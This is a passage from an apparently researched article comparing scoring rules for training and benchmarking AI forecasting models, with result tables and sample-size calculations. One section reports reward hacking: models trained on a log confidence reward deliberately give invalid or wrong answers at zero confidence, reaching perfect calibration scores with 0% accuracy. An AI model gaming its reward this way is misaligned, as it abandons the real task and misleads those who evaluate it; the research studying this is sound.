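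*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated the problem on simulated events with known probabilities. With a log reward, the ECE was 0.239 with division by the standard deviation and 0.002 without it. With the division, the trained model gave every event either the lowest or the highest probability available. A strictly proper reward therefore doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training method distorts it. Turtel and colleagues left out the division.

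### Results for the five rules

Turtel and colleagues sampled five responses to each test question and scored all of them. The table includes AUC, the probability that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training reward | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score | ECE | AUC | Average length in tokens |
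|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.8165 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.8177 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.8144 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.8141 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.8098 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.7903 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

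The log-trained model has the lowest log loss, with the Brier-trained model second. The Brier-trained model has the best Brier score, spherical score and AUC. The log-trained model is second on the Brier score, but the gap is only 0.0005, about a fortieth of either model's improvement over the original and probably too small to detect with 965 questions. The log-trained model has the lowest ECE, and the Brier-trained model ranks fourth of the five. A developer choosing the "best calibrated" model would therefore pick a different one by ECE than by Brier score.

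The spherical-trained model doesn't lead on any measure and ranks third on the spherical score. The Beta(8,8)-trained model does worst of the five on every measure except AUC, even on the Beta(8,8) score.

The leaders change if each question gets a single forecast, either from one response or from the median of the five.

| Measure | One response | Median of five | All five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
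| Log loss | Beta(2,8) | Brier | Log |
| Brier score | Beta(2,8) | Brier | Brier |
| Spherical score | Spherical | Brier | Brier |
| ECE | Beta(2,8) | Beta(2,8) | Log |
| AUC | Brier | Brier | Brier |

When the median of repeated answers is used, the Brier-trained model has a lower log loss than the log-trained one (0.503 against 0.505). So a leaderboard's order can depend on how it combines repeated answers, even when the measure stays the same.

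### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also split each model's improvement in Brier score into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is variation that doesn't. Two of the paper's authors, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, helped develop the method, which estimates all three by assuming that forecasts come from hidden, normally distributed signals.

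The table gives each part's contribution as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. A negative number means the part made the score worse.

| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
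| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

Most of the improvement came from reducing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original model did, which suits a set where fewer than three in ten events happened. The log- and Brier-trained models improved by almost the same amount overall, but the log-trained model gained more from reducing noise and the Brier-trained model gained more from information.

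Averaging several responses cancels some of the noise in a model's forecasts but can't add information the model lacks, so it helps a noisier, better-informed model more. Consistent with this, taking the median of five responses lowered the Brier-trained model's Brier score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026. Someone who will act on a single response has more reason to prefer the less noisy model.

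The split is only an estimate. Its totals differ from the measured improvements by one to two percentage points, and they put the log-trained model slightly ahead of the Brier-trained one, although the Brier-trained model was ahead in the measured results.

### Repeating the training

Training involves chance because the model samples its responses at random. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The table gives the averages, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

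| Measure | Log reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.5126 (0.5096–0.5184) | 0.5242 (0.5195–0.5268) |
| Brier score | 0.1651 (0.1638–0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635–0.1682) |
| ECE | 0.0426 (0.0312–0.0632) | 0.0655 (0.0589–0.0732) |
| AUC | 0.7395 (0.7354–0.7431) | 0.7395 (0.7331–0.7521) |

The Brier-trained model's leads in Brier score and AUC disappeared. The log-trained models have the better average Brier score, and AUC is tied. The log-trained models' lead in log loss held up best, with all three beating all three Brier-trained models. If the scoring rule made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The log-trained models also have a better average ECE, but the two groups' ranges overlap.

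The Brier-trained models again had more information, while the log-trained models again had less noise and less bias. The Brier-trained models' extra information and extra noise seem to offset each other in AUC. The method puts the probability of each difference above 99.9%, which looks too confident for a general claim about the two rules based on only three runs of each.

The other three rules had one run each. Brier scores varied by 0.003 to 0.005 between seeds, and the log-, Brier-, spherical- and Beta(2,8)-trained models in the main experiment were all within 0.0032 of one another, so their order on that measure could easily be chance. The Beta(8,8)-trained model was further behind, but its responses were about seven times as long as the shortest ones, so the five models didn't use equal amounts of computation.

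The experiment also used only one base model and one dataset, and Turtel and colleagues used the same settings for every rule instead of tuning them separately. Beta(2,8) might do worse on questions where most events happen. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which builds forecasting models and whose software generated the questions. The company has an interest in showing that training improves forecasts, but it's less clear that the company would benefit from one rule beating another.

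### Other comparisons of Brier and log rewards

Ye and colleagues got a different result with GLM-4.5-Air, another open model, which they trained to search for news before forecasting. Many of their questions had more than two possible outcomes, so their Brier score added up the squared errors over all the options. The Brier-trained version was better on both the Brier score (0.673 against 0.687) and log loss (1.515 against 1.542).

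Part of that lead came from badly formatted answers, which received the worst possible score. The log-trained version gave 13 of these in 3,188 forecasts and the Brier-trained version gave three. Excluding the badly formatted answers shrinks the gap in log loss from 0.027 to about 0.010, and the gap in Brier score from 0.014 to about 0.010. Dividing by the standard deviation worsened the log-trained version's Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779, a much larger effect than changing the rule.

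Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Mantic reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, but gives no figures for the log-trained version. It suggests the Brier score was more stable because it is bounded, which makes the training signal less variable.

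*REHEARSE* (2025) compares the log rule with another strictly proper rule in a game meant to improve a language model's stated confidence. Across two models, two datasets and five seeds, the log rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. The average differences were 0.011 in ECE and 0.007 in Brier score, within one standard deviation. Together, these experiments don't show that either the log or the Brier rule is generally better for training.

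### Models that choose their own answers

The choice of rule can matter much more when a model has to answer a question and state its confidence that the answer is right. Unlike a forecaster, who can't affect whether an event happens, the model can give a wrong answer on purpose. If the reward is only a proper score for the stated confidence, the model can get a perfect reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

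Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deal with this by adding one point for a correct answer to a Brier reward. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p. Its expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which always increases with p, so the model does best by giving its best answer. With a log reward, the expected total is instead

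p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.3, this is −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Trying to answer is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.65.

Damani and colleagues compared log and Brier training in a simple game in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The log-trained model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 0%. The Brier-trained model was right 34% of the time. Yet the log-trained model scored better on both calibration measures, for which lower is better. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, compared with 0.02 and 0.22 for the Brier-trained model.

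On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages, the log-trained model was only slightly less accurate than the Brier-trained model (59.5% against 62.1%) and had a higher ECE (0.07 against 0.03).

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found the problem on ordinary questions as well. They trained a smaller model on a version of HotpotQA with some of the passages removed. Rewarding correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. Adding a log reward to the point for correctness reduced these to 20% and 2%. The model gains more by giving up on questions it is likely to get wrong, which explains the larger relative drop on hard ones. Reducing the log reward to about a fifth of its size prevented the collapse.

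Another solution is to train only the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer first, then kept the answer fixed while they trained its stated confidence with a log reward. The model therefore couldn't increase its reward by answering badly, and its calibration improved substantially.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees, all designed so that models can't gain by deliberately answering wrong. Models generally became less overconfident as the relative penalty for overconfidence increased. One of the rewards has a weight of 1/(1 − t) at threshold t, so it puts the most weight on high thresholds and penalizes a confidence slightly above the true probability of being correct more than one equally far below. Machete found the same asymmetry when scoring existing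 forecasts, and in these experiments it affected the forecasts that models learned to make.

### Whether benchmarks favor models trained on their own score

Training the same model under several scoring rules can isolate the effect of the training reward, which a leaderboard can't do because its models also differ in size, data and other choices their developers made. If models do best on the score used to train them, a benchmark's choice of score gives some developers an advantage unrelated to how much their models know.

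The evidence that training on a scoring rule gives a model an advantage on that rule is mixed. Turtel and colleagues' log-trained models did better on log loss in every repeat, but their Brier-trained models had no consistent lead on the Brier score. Models trained on the other three rules weren't the best on their own scores in the main test. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the Brier-trained version did better even on log loss. Mantic also trained its model with the Brier score but tested it on a rescaled log score. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 points, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's.

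Being tested with the rule used in training could still decide the order of closely matched systems. The log-trained models' average lead in log loss was 0.0116, which is larger than the gap between the log- and Beta(2,8)-trained models in the main test. Benchmark organizers could ask developers which rule they used in training. They could also report a second proper score, so readers can see whether a model's lead depends on being tested with its training rule.

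## Live forecasting benchmarks scored in several ways

Prophet Arena publishes three measures for every model it tests, so its results can show how much a ranking depends on the measure. Each day, Yang and colleagues add 20 events from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. One event can contain many yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship. Every model gets the latest market prices and the same news reports, which a search agent based on GPT-4o collects. The model then assigns a probability to each market.

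The published results cover 72,136 markets across 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. They exclude forecasts made less than three hours before an event resolved. The results include 23 model configurations, some of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

The three measures are the Brier score, ECE with ten bins, and the average return from a simple betting strategy. The strategy is to bet $1 on each market, buying "yes" if the model's probability is above the price and "no" otherwise. A return of 0.90 means the bettor got back 90 cents for each dollar bet. Yang and colleagues highlight these five models.

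| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | ECE | Rank | Return per $1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 1 | 0.042 | 2 | 0.943 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 2 | 0.043 | 3 | 0.864 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3 | 0.041 | 1 | 0.909 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 4 | 0.067 | 5 | 0.883 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 5 | 0.060 | 4 | 0.805 | 5 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | – | 0.069 | – | 0.899 | – |

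The market's prices have a better Brier score than every model except GPT-5, but a worse ECE than all five models. Claude Sonnet 4's lead in ECE is only 0.001, and the paper gives no margin of error for ECE.

Claude Sonnet 4 also loses first place among all 23 configurations. OpenAI's o3 has the lowest ECE, 0.030, and the fourth-best Brier score among the models, 0.188. Across the 23 configurations, the rank correlation between Brier score and ECE is 0.88. Adding the market as a 24th forecaster lowers the correlation to 0.77, because the market ranks third by Brier score and 19th by ECE.

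The 23 configurations form 253 pairs. Although Brier score and ECE have a correlation of 0.88, they disagree about which configuration is better in 34 of those pairs, or 13%. In 26 of the 34, the Brier scores differ by no more than 0.005, about the size of the margins of error. Six of the other eight involve Llama 4 Scout, which has one of the worst Brier scores but a better ECE than several stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

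The reversals occur partly because calibration error usually contributes little to the Brier score. If a model's forecasts were off by 0.05 in every bin, the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition would be only 0.0025. The models answer the same questions, so most of the difference in their Brier scores must come from resolution.

The paper also weights markets differently for the two measures. It averages the Brier score within each event first, so every event counts equally, while its ECE counts every market equally. An event with 200 markets therefore has 200 times as much influence on ECE as an event with one market, but the same influence on the Brier score. Some of the disagreement may come from this weighting rather than from the measures themselves.

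### Betting returns and smaller samples

Betting returns are only weakly related to either ranking. The rank correlation between Brier score and return is about 0.15 across the 23 configurations. Claude Opus 4.1 has the highest return, 0.982, but only the ninth-best Brier score. Every model loses money on average. Returns also vary a lot by chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.1 is 0.093, more than half the gap between the highest and lowest returns.

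Even when luck is averaged out, a forecast with a better Brier score can lead to a worse bet. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a 60% chance of happening and the market price is 50 cents. One model forecasts 45% and another forecasts 90%. The 45% forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.2625 against 0.33), but a bettor who follows it buys "no" and loses an average of 10 cents per contract. A bettor who follows the 90% forecast buys "yes" and gains an average of 10 cents.

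The disagreement over which model is best calibrated also disappears in a smaller sample. Yang and colleagues tested the five models on 100 events to see whether the prompt's wording mattered. With the usual prompt, GPT-5 ranked first by both Brier score (0.165) and ECE (0.020), while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked third by ECE. Grok-4's ECE was 0.117, nearly three times its value on the full set. GPT-5 kept the best Brier score under every prompt variation that asked for a probability. But when the researchers asked for a yes-or-no answer ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the forecast, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best Brier score.

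Sports events make up 76% of the full set, so Yang and colleagues checked whether the Brier ranking depended on them. In a set with equal numbers of sports, entertainment, politics and other events, the five models stayed in the same order, but the market fell behind Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.001. The researchers didn't repeat this check for ECE.

These results date from October 2025, and the leading labs have since replaced most of the models. They are still useful for comparing the measures because all three rankings use the same forecasts.

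### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's market questions come from sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, while software generates its dataset questions from databases of economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts. The overall ranking gives the two types of question equal weight, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes.

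The benchmark adjusts its Brier score for question difficulty because its forecasters don't all answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the original superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common. The comparison with humans therefore depends on how well the benchmark estimates difficulty.

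Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported its results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people know what a Brier score of 0.086 means. On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100%, one who always says 50% scores 50%, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 0%. The Brier score of 0.086, which was the superforecasters' score at the time, converts to 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 converts to 67.9%. These percentages aren't the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores only 51%.

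The announcement said that the index was strictly proper because it always moves in the opposite direction to the Brier score, which is strictly proper. A reader pointed out that this was wrong. On a single question, the square root of the Brier score is the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this and published an addendum explaining why the error didn't affect the ranking.

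The square root doesn't change the ranking because the benchmark takes it after averaging, so the system with the lower average Brier score always has the higher index. The incentive to exaggerate also shrinks as the number of questions grows. A forecaster who had to give the same probability for each of 100 independent events, each with a 60% chance, would maximize the expected index by saying about 60.1%.

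Taking the square root before averaging could change the ranking. Suppose system X has a Brier score of 0.04 on market questions and 0.15 on dataset questions, while system Y scores 0.09 on both. Y has the better average Brier score, 0.090 against 0.095. But if an organizer calculated an index for each type of question and then averaged the two, X would rank first, with 70.6% against Y's 70%.

The new scale can also change conclusions about trends. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the progress of the best AI systems and projected that they would match superforecasters in March 2027 on the Brier score and in May 2027 on the index. Both dates now look too late. By mid-2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the top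 AI entries. The p-value was 0.41 for an entry from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Small differences are hard to detect, so these tests don't prove that the AI systems are as good as superforecasters.

Superforecasters still had the highest overall score in mid-2026, at 69.3%, according to Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*. The company's own model, Foresight-v3, was fourth with 67.7%. Lightning Rod has an interest in this comparison, but its account agrees with the institute's.

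### Metaculus and the peer score

Metaculus compares forecasters using a peer score based on log loss. For each question, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, subtracts the average of the other forecasters' logarithms, and multiplies the difference by 100. A positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average.

Suppose one bot gives an event an 80% chance and two others say 60% and 50%. If the event happens, the first bot's peer score is

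100 × (ln 0.8 − (ln 0.6 + ln 0.5)/2) = 38.

If the event doesn't happen, the bot's peer score is −80. The bot can't change the other forecasts, so honest forecasting still maximizes its expected score. When all the bots answer every question, ranking them by peer score gives almost the same order as ranking them by log loss. When some skip questions, total peer scores can produce a different order. A skipped question adds zero to the total, as an average forecast would, so a bot does better by skipping a question than by giving a worse-than-average forecast.

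Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and bot makers seem to have adapted. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, describes a fall 2025 survey of bot makers. Among the winners, capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the practice most strongly associated with doing better, with a correlation of 0.48. The survey doesn't show that capping caused the better results, but such an association would be expected under log loss. Bot makers would have less reason to cap forecasts in a tournament that used the Brier score.

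Professional forecasters remain ahead of bots on Metaculus. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 bots and 297 questions about events in the first five months of 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions and beat the ten best bots.

Metaculus also runs a continuous leaderboard of major AI models, whose scale sets GPT-4o's skill at zero. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best model in May 2026, Gemini 3.1, was close to the combined forecast of the Metaculus community but well behind the professionals. The leaderboard tests models as released. A separate Metaculus analysis found that building a specialized forecasting system around a model helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

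### Why comparing two benchmarks is not enough

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best humans on ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score, but not on Metaculus, which uses log loss. Almost everything else differs between the two benchmarks too, so this comparison can't show whether AI systems make more of the confident mistakes that log loss punishes. ForecastBench gives half its weight to questions generated from databases, the benchmarks compare AI systems with different groups of people, and the systems have different prompts and tools.

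Different questions can reorder models even when the scoring rule, prompt and tools stay the same. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models no tools and asked them about 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On sports questions that resolved after June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best Brier score of the four Claude models, 0.195. On cryptocurrency questions from the same period, it had the worst of the four, 0.176, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the best, 0.164. These gaps may be partly due to chance, but a benchmark with more sports questions would still have ranked Sonnet higher.

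The same study shows that a better score on new questions need not mean better forecasting. Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.207 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.193 on those that resolved after June 2025. Its calibration error fell from 0.023 to 0.012, but its resolution also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034. The later questions also had a lower uncertainty term (0.215 against 0.233), which improved the score regardless of the model's forecasts.

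Isolating the effect of the scoring rule requires scoring the same forecasts under different rules. This shows whether the systems' ranking changes, but it can't show which system's probabilities are closer to the true ones, because each real event happens only once. Simulations such as ForecastBench-Sim can measure how close the probabilities are directly, but only for simulated events.

### Rescoring ForecastBench's public forecasts

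ForecastBench publishes its forecasts, so anyone can score them by other rules. Nobody seems to have published a ranking of its entries by both Brier score and log loss, although it would be simple to calculate. Three outside analyses measure the forecasts in other ways.

*Beyond Brier* subtracts the market price's score from each model's score on market questions. As expected mathematically, this gives the same ranking as the Brier score in all 25 rounds of questions. The paper also finds that adding the models' forecasts to the market price barely improves predictions, as measured by log-likelihood.

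Another measure it tests is the weight a model's forecast should get when combined with the price. In a split-half test, which checks whether results from one half of the data match those from the other, this measure's reliability was only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. When a measure is this noisy, its disagreement with the Brier score may be due to noise rather than to any difference between the models.

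*The Copier Line* uses the benchmark's own score to measure how well a forecaster would do by repeating the market price it was shown. In 423,396 forecasts on market questions, copying gave a Brier Index of 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points above the copier and Cassi AI's entry scored 5.67 points above it, but these leads were significant only without the correction. A high rank on market questions may therefore reflect good use of the price more than independent insight. Log loss wouldn't solve this problem, because the copier would get the same log loss as the market.

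Results in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) show that using ECE instead of the Brier score can change the order of ForecastBench's forecasters. The researchers sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, and tested whether combining two weaker models could match the best one in the group. This gave 1,121 comparisons between a pair of models and a group's best model. With the researchers' main method, the pair did at least as well as the best model by Brier score in 315 comparisons and by ECE in 772. So in at least 457 comparisons, or 41%, the pair must have matched or beaten the best model on ECE while losing to it on the Brier score.

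This share is probably much higher than it would be for two ordinary models. Peng and colleagues chose the best model in each group by its Brier score on the test questions, which gives it an advantage on that measure but not on ECE. Their method also recalibrates the forecasts somewhat. It multiplies each model's probability by a weight and adds the results, and the weights don't have to sum to one. One pair had weights of 0.52 and 0.14, so if both models gave a probability of 60%, the combined forecast was about 40%. Lowering forecasts this way reduces ECE if the original forecasts tended to be too high.

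### Reversals in other published tables

A few papers from 2026 report both a squared and a logarithmic score for the same models. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest comparison. It replays resolved Polymarket events, showing models only the news available on a given date. It tests 12 models on 230 events under three conditions: without tools, with search and other tools, and with tools plus a notebook that the model carries from one date to the next. Many of the questions have several possible answers, so the paper uses the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

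The other probability score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, minus the logarithm of the probability the market gave to it. It ranks models by log loss, with probabilities clipped at 0.001. It covers only forecasts with an available market price, so the two scores may not use exactly the same forecasts.

The 12 models form 198 pairs across the three conditions. The Brier and log scores rank seven of these pairs (4%) differently, while accuracy and the Brier score rank 11 differently. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first on both the Brier and log scores under all three conditions, but GPT-5.5 is more accurate in both conditions with tools.

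In four of the seven reversals between the Brier and log scores, the two systems nearly tie on at least one of the scores. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have Brier scores of 0.758, 0.759 and 0.762, and the log score reverses their order, with gaps of less than 0.01. With the notebook, Qwen3.5's Brier score is 0.015 better than Kimi K2.5's, but their log scores differ by only 0.002.

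The other three reversals all involve the same two models.

| Condition | Nemotron 3 Super: Brier | gpt-oss-120b: Brier | Nemotron 3 Super: log score | gpt-oss-120b: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.882 | 0.896 | −1.516 | −1.378 |
| Tools | 0.695 | 0.699 | −0.743 | −0.594 |
| Tools and notebook | 0.688 | 0.696 | −0.720 | −0.584 |

Lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better, so Nemotron is slightly ahead by Brier score and clearly behind by log score every time. One would expect this pattern if Nemotron more often gave a tiny probability to the outcome that occurred.

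Failed answers are another possible explanation for the reversal when the models had tools but no notebook, but they can't explain it when the models had no tools. Ye and colleagues replaced each unusable answer with equal probabilities for all the options, which protects a model from a very bad log score. With tools but no notebook, gpt-oss-120b gave unusable answers 19% of the time. Without tools, only Nemotron of the two gave unusable answers more than 5% of the time, and it still had the worse log score.

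*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) compares four models on Polymarket questions. The questions had not yet resolved, so the paper measures how far each forecast was from the market price, using both the squared difference and a log loss that treats the price as the true probability. The results show how closely the models agree with the market, not how accurate they are. With all the questions pooled, both measures rank the models in the same order: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

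The paper also gives separate results for eight subjects, such as elections and climate. Comparing the four models two at a time within each subject gives 48 pairs, and in 12 of them, which model scores better depends on the measure. Five of the 12 are in the companies category, where all four models have squared gaps between 0.1135 and 0.1156. The largest reversal is in finance, where GPT-5.5 is closer to the market than Gemini by squared gap (0.0780 against 0.0957) but further away by log loss (0.757 against 0.722).

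That reversal may come from missing answers. GPT-5.5 gave 1,104 forecasts, compared with more than 1,300 for each of the others. A model that copied the market exactly would have a squared gap of zero on any question, but its log loss would be higher on questions where the price was near 50%. Two models that answered different questions can therefore have different log losses even if they follow the market equally well. Six of the 12 reversals involve GPT-5.5. In the other six, the squared gaps differ by less than 0.007.

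Bhaskara and colleagues also report Brier scores and Murphy's calibration term from a separate test of how well the models remembered past events. Both measures rank the four models in the same order, but this agreement is weak evidence about either measure because the published terms of Murphy's decomposition don't add up to the Brier score. For Claude Opus 4.7, they give 0.211 + 0.010 − 0.003 = 0.218, more than twice the reported Brier score of 0.102.

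The next table separates close pairs from the rest. A pair counts as close if its squared scores differ by at most 0.005, or 0.010 for Ye and colleagues because their scale is twice as long.

| Source | Measures compared | All pairs reversed | Close pairs reversed | Other pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Brier score and ECE | 34 of 253 | 26 of 75 | 8 of 178 |
| Ye and colleagues | Brier and log scores | 7 of 198 | 5 of 15 | 2 of 183 |
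| Bhaskara and colleagues, by subject | Squared gap and log loss | 12 of 48 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 33 |

Reversals between squared and logarithmic scores occur mainly among close pairs. Reversals between the Brier score and ECE do too, which is less expected because ECE ignores resolution. About a third of close pairs are reversed in each of the first two rows. The overall rate is higher in Prophet Arena largely because 30% of its pairs are close, compared with 8% in Forecast-Dojo.

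These counts are too small to establish that ECE and log loss reorder close competitors equally often. The pairs also aren't independent, because one unusual model can produce several reversals, and the same 12 models appear three times in the second row. Among pairs that aren't close, ECE reverses the Brier score's ordering about 4% of the time and log loss does so about 1% of the time, but the log loss figure is based on only two reversals.

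## Sample sizes needed to separate two systems

Both a change of scoring rule and chance are most likely to reorder systems with similar scores. A benchmark with too few questions can put two such systems in the wrong order even when everyone agrees on the scoring rule.

### The noise in a paired difference

Suppose two systems forecast a and b for an event with probability q. The difference between their Brier scores is

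(a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2y(a − b).

Only the outcome y depends on luck. Its variance is q(1 − q), so the variance of the difference is

4q(1 − q)(a − b)².

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive this formula for the difference between an AI agent's score and the market's. The noise in that difference depends on how far apart the two forecasts are, regardless of which is better. If both systems give the same forecast, the difference is zero whatever happens, so the question provides no evidence about which system is better.

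Comparing systems question by question removes the luck they share, because a surprising result that hurts both scores barely changes the gap between them. In Li and colleagues' test on questions that resolved after June 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193) and Claude Opus 4.6 had a score of 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). The interval for the paired difference runs from 0.001 to 0.017, which excludes zero and suggests that the newer model did worse, even though the two models' separate intervals overlap heavily.

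Pairing helps most when two models make similar mistakes. The squared errors of the four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 on these questions. If two models' errors are equally variable, pairing at that correlation cuts the variance of the difference between their scores to a quarter of its unpaired value, which is equivalent to having four times as many questions. The correlation between Claude and Qwen models was 0.53, so pairing them is equivalent to having only about twice as many questions.

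### From noise to a number of questions

The average of n independent differences has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of √(variance/n). A one-sided 5% test declares a system better if its lead exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which would happen only 5% of the time if the two systems were equally good. For the better system to pass this test 80% of the time, known as 80% power, its true lead must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Solving for n gives

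n = 6.18 × variance / gap².

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov apply this to events with a probability of 0.5 and forecasts that are 0.15 apart, for which the variance is 0.0225.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the gap between two systems' expected scores quadruples the number of questions needed to separate them, if the noise stays the same. Forecasts that are further apart create more noise, but they usually widen the gap too. If one system is exactly right, the gap between forecasts a and b is (a − b)², so doubling the distance between them cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter.

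Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend at least 140 forecasts before drawing conclusions about ranking, but by their formula, 140 is enough only for gaps of about 0.03 or more. Their published leaderboard comes from a simulation with about 350 forecasts per agent. Names such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are placeholders in that simulation, so the leaderboard is not evidence about those models. Even the top simulated agent's lead over the market, 0.0049, was not statistically significant.

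The table assumes that the paired difference between two systems has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. This seems realistic, since Li and colleagues' intervals imply a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.16 for two Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 differed by only 0.003 on 1,502 questions. Reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take about 15,000 questions.

In Turtel and colleagues' training experiment, the Brier-trained model's Brier score was 0.0005 better than the log-trained model's. The base rate was 28.5%, so if the two models' forecasts typically differed by 0.1, the per-question difference in Brier score would have a variance of about 0.008. Detecting the gap would then take about 200,000 questions. The test had 965, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 0.007 or more. If the forecasts typically differed by 0.05, detecting the 0.0005 gap would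 still take about 50,000 questions.

The variance formula accounts only for chance in the outcomes. Results also depend on which questions a benchmark includes, because its organizers could have asked others and a system may do better on some subjects than others. Researchers can account for both kinds of variation by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the benchmark's questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shifts the per-question differences between two systems so that they average zero, then draws 10,000 samples from them to estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce.

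### Log loss and the rare-event pair

The calculation for log loss is almost the same. Write the log-odds of a forecast p as ln(p/(1 − p)). The difference between two log losses is then a constant minus y times the difference in log-odds, so its variance is

q(1 − q) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)².

The difference in log-odds replaces 2(a − b) in the Brier formula, and it can be very large when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.98 differ by 0.70 in log-odds, while 2(a − b) is only 0.02.

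For the two flood models, which forecast 0.1% and 2.5% when the true probability is 1%, the formulas give these results.

| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | A (0.1%) | B (2.5%) |
| Expected gap | 0.000144 | 0.0081 |
| Standard deviation per question | 0.0048 | 0.323 |
| Questions needed | about 6,800 | about 9,800 |

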